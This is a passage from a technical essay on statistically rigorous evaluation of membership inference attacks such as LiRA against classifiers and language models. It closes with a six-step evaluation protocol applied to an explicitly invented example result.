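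Random guessing will sometimes rank a few members above every non-member. With equal numbers of each, the chance that the top $k$ are all members is about $1/2^k$, or about 3% for the top five. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, extend this calculation to any number of false positives. They ran LiRA on about 73,600 combinations of datasets, algorithms and settings, and only 97 results were statistically significant at their strictest FPR. Three of their datasets were small (one had 583 records and the other two had fewer than 2,000), so a non-significant result on these is weak evidence that a model does not leak.

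Using more target models shows how much the result varies and provides more false positives to count. When Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues ran LiRA on their standard CIFAR-10 networks, the TPR averaged 10.3% at an FPR of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between targets. At an FPR of 0.001%, which allowed no false positives in their pools, it averaged 4.0% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Relative to its average, the TPR varied about five times as much at the stricter FPR.

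The single cutoff on the model's outputs did no better than guessing on average, but its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% had a standard deviation of 0.027 percentage points. A test on one target model could easily have given a TPR of 0.05% or 0.15%, which someone might read as a failure or a modest success.

With 20 target models and 25,000 non-members each, an FPR of 0.01% corresponds to 50 false positives, and the interval narrows to about 0.007% to 0.013%. This interval is somewhat too narrow if the models share images, because the same odd photograph may cause a false positive on many of them.

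Testing on several target models matters even more for claims about particular examples. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), another version of the paper by Hayes and colleagues, reports how often LiRA identified each text as a member across 64 target models. For many texts, the standard deviation of that probability was above 0.2. LiRA may therefore identify a text as a member on one model but miss it on another that also trained on it.

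### A protocol, applied to one result

A hypothetical paper reports an AUC of 0.80 for the gradient norm on an image classifier. It used 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, but 20,000 of the non-members came from other collections. All figures in this example are invented. An evaluator could test the result in this order.

1. Replace the pool with a random split of one dataset, and check it on a model that trained on neither half. The AUC on that model is 0.50, as it should be. On the target model it is now 0.62, so most of the original advantage came from the outside images.
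2. Compute the loss on the same examples. Its AUC is 0.61. DeLong's test finds a real difference from 0.62, but a very small one.
3. Group the examples by their average confidence on models that did not train on them. Within these groups, the gradient norm's AUC rises from 0.51 for the easiest fifth to 0.78 for the hardest. The score is therefore detecting an effect of training, mainly on hard examples.
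4. Compare each example's gradient on models trained with and without it. On average, training multiplies the gradient norm by 0.55 and the length of the error vector by 0.56. The rest of the gradient changes by only about 2%.
5. Fit a predictor to half of the examples, using confidence on the target model and on the reference models. On the other half, its AUC is 0.740. Adding the gradient norm on the target and its average on the reference models gives 0.741, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.001 to 0.003.
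6. Repeat the test on 20 target models, allowing two false positives on each. The gradient norm finds 46 members in total, alongside 40 false positives, which is about what guessing would achieve.

The order matters because no later step can correct a biased pool, and because step 3 tests something different from steps 4 and 5. The evaluator can conclude that membership affects the gradient norm almost entirely through confidence, and that the norm can't support an accusation about any particular image. If the gain in step 5 had been 0.03, with an interval well above zero, the gradient norm would have contained useful information that confidence did not. The evaluator would still have needed step 6 to determine whether that information could identify anyone.
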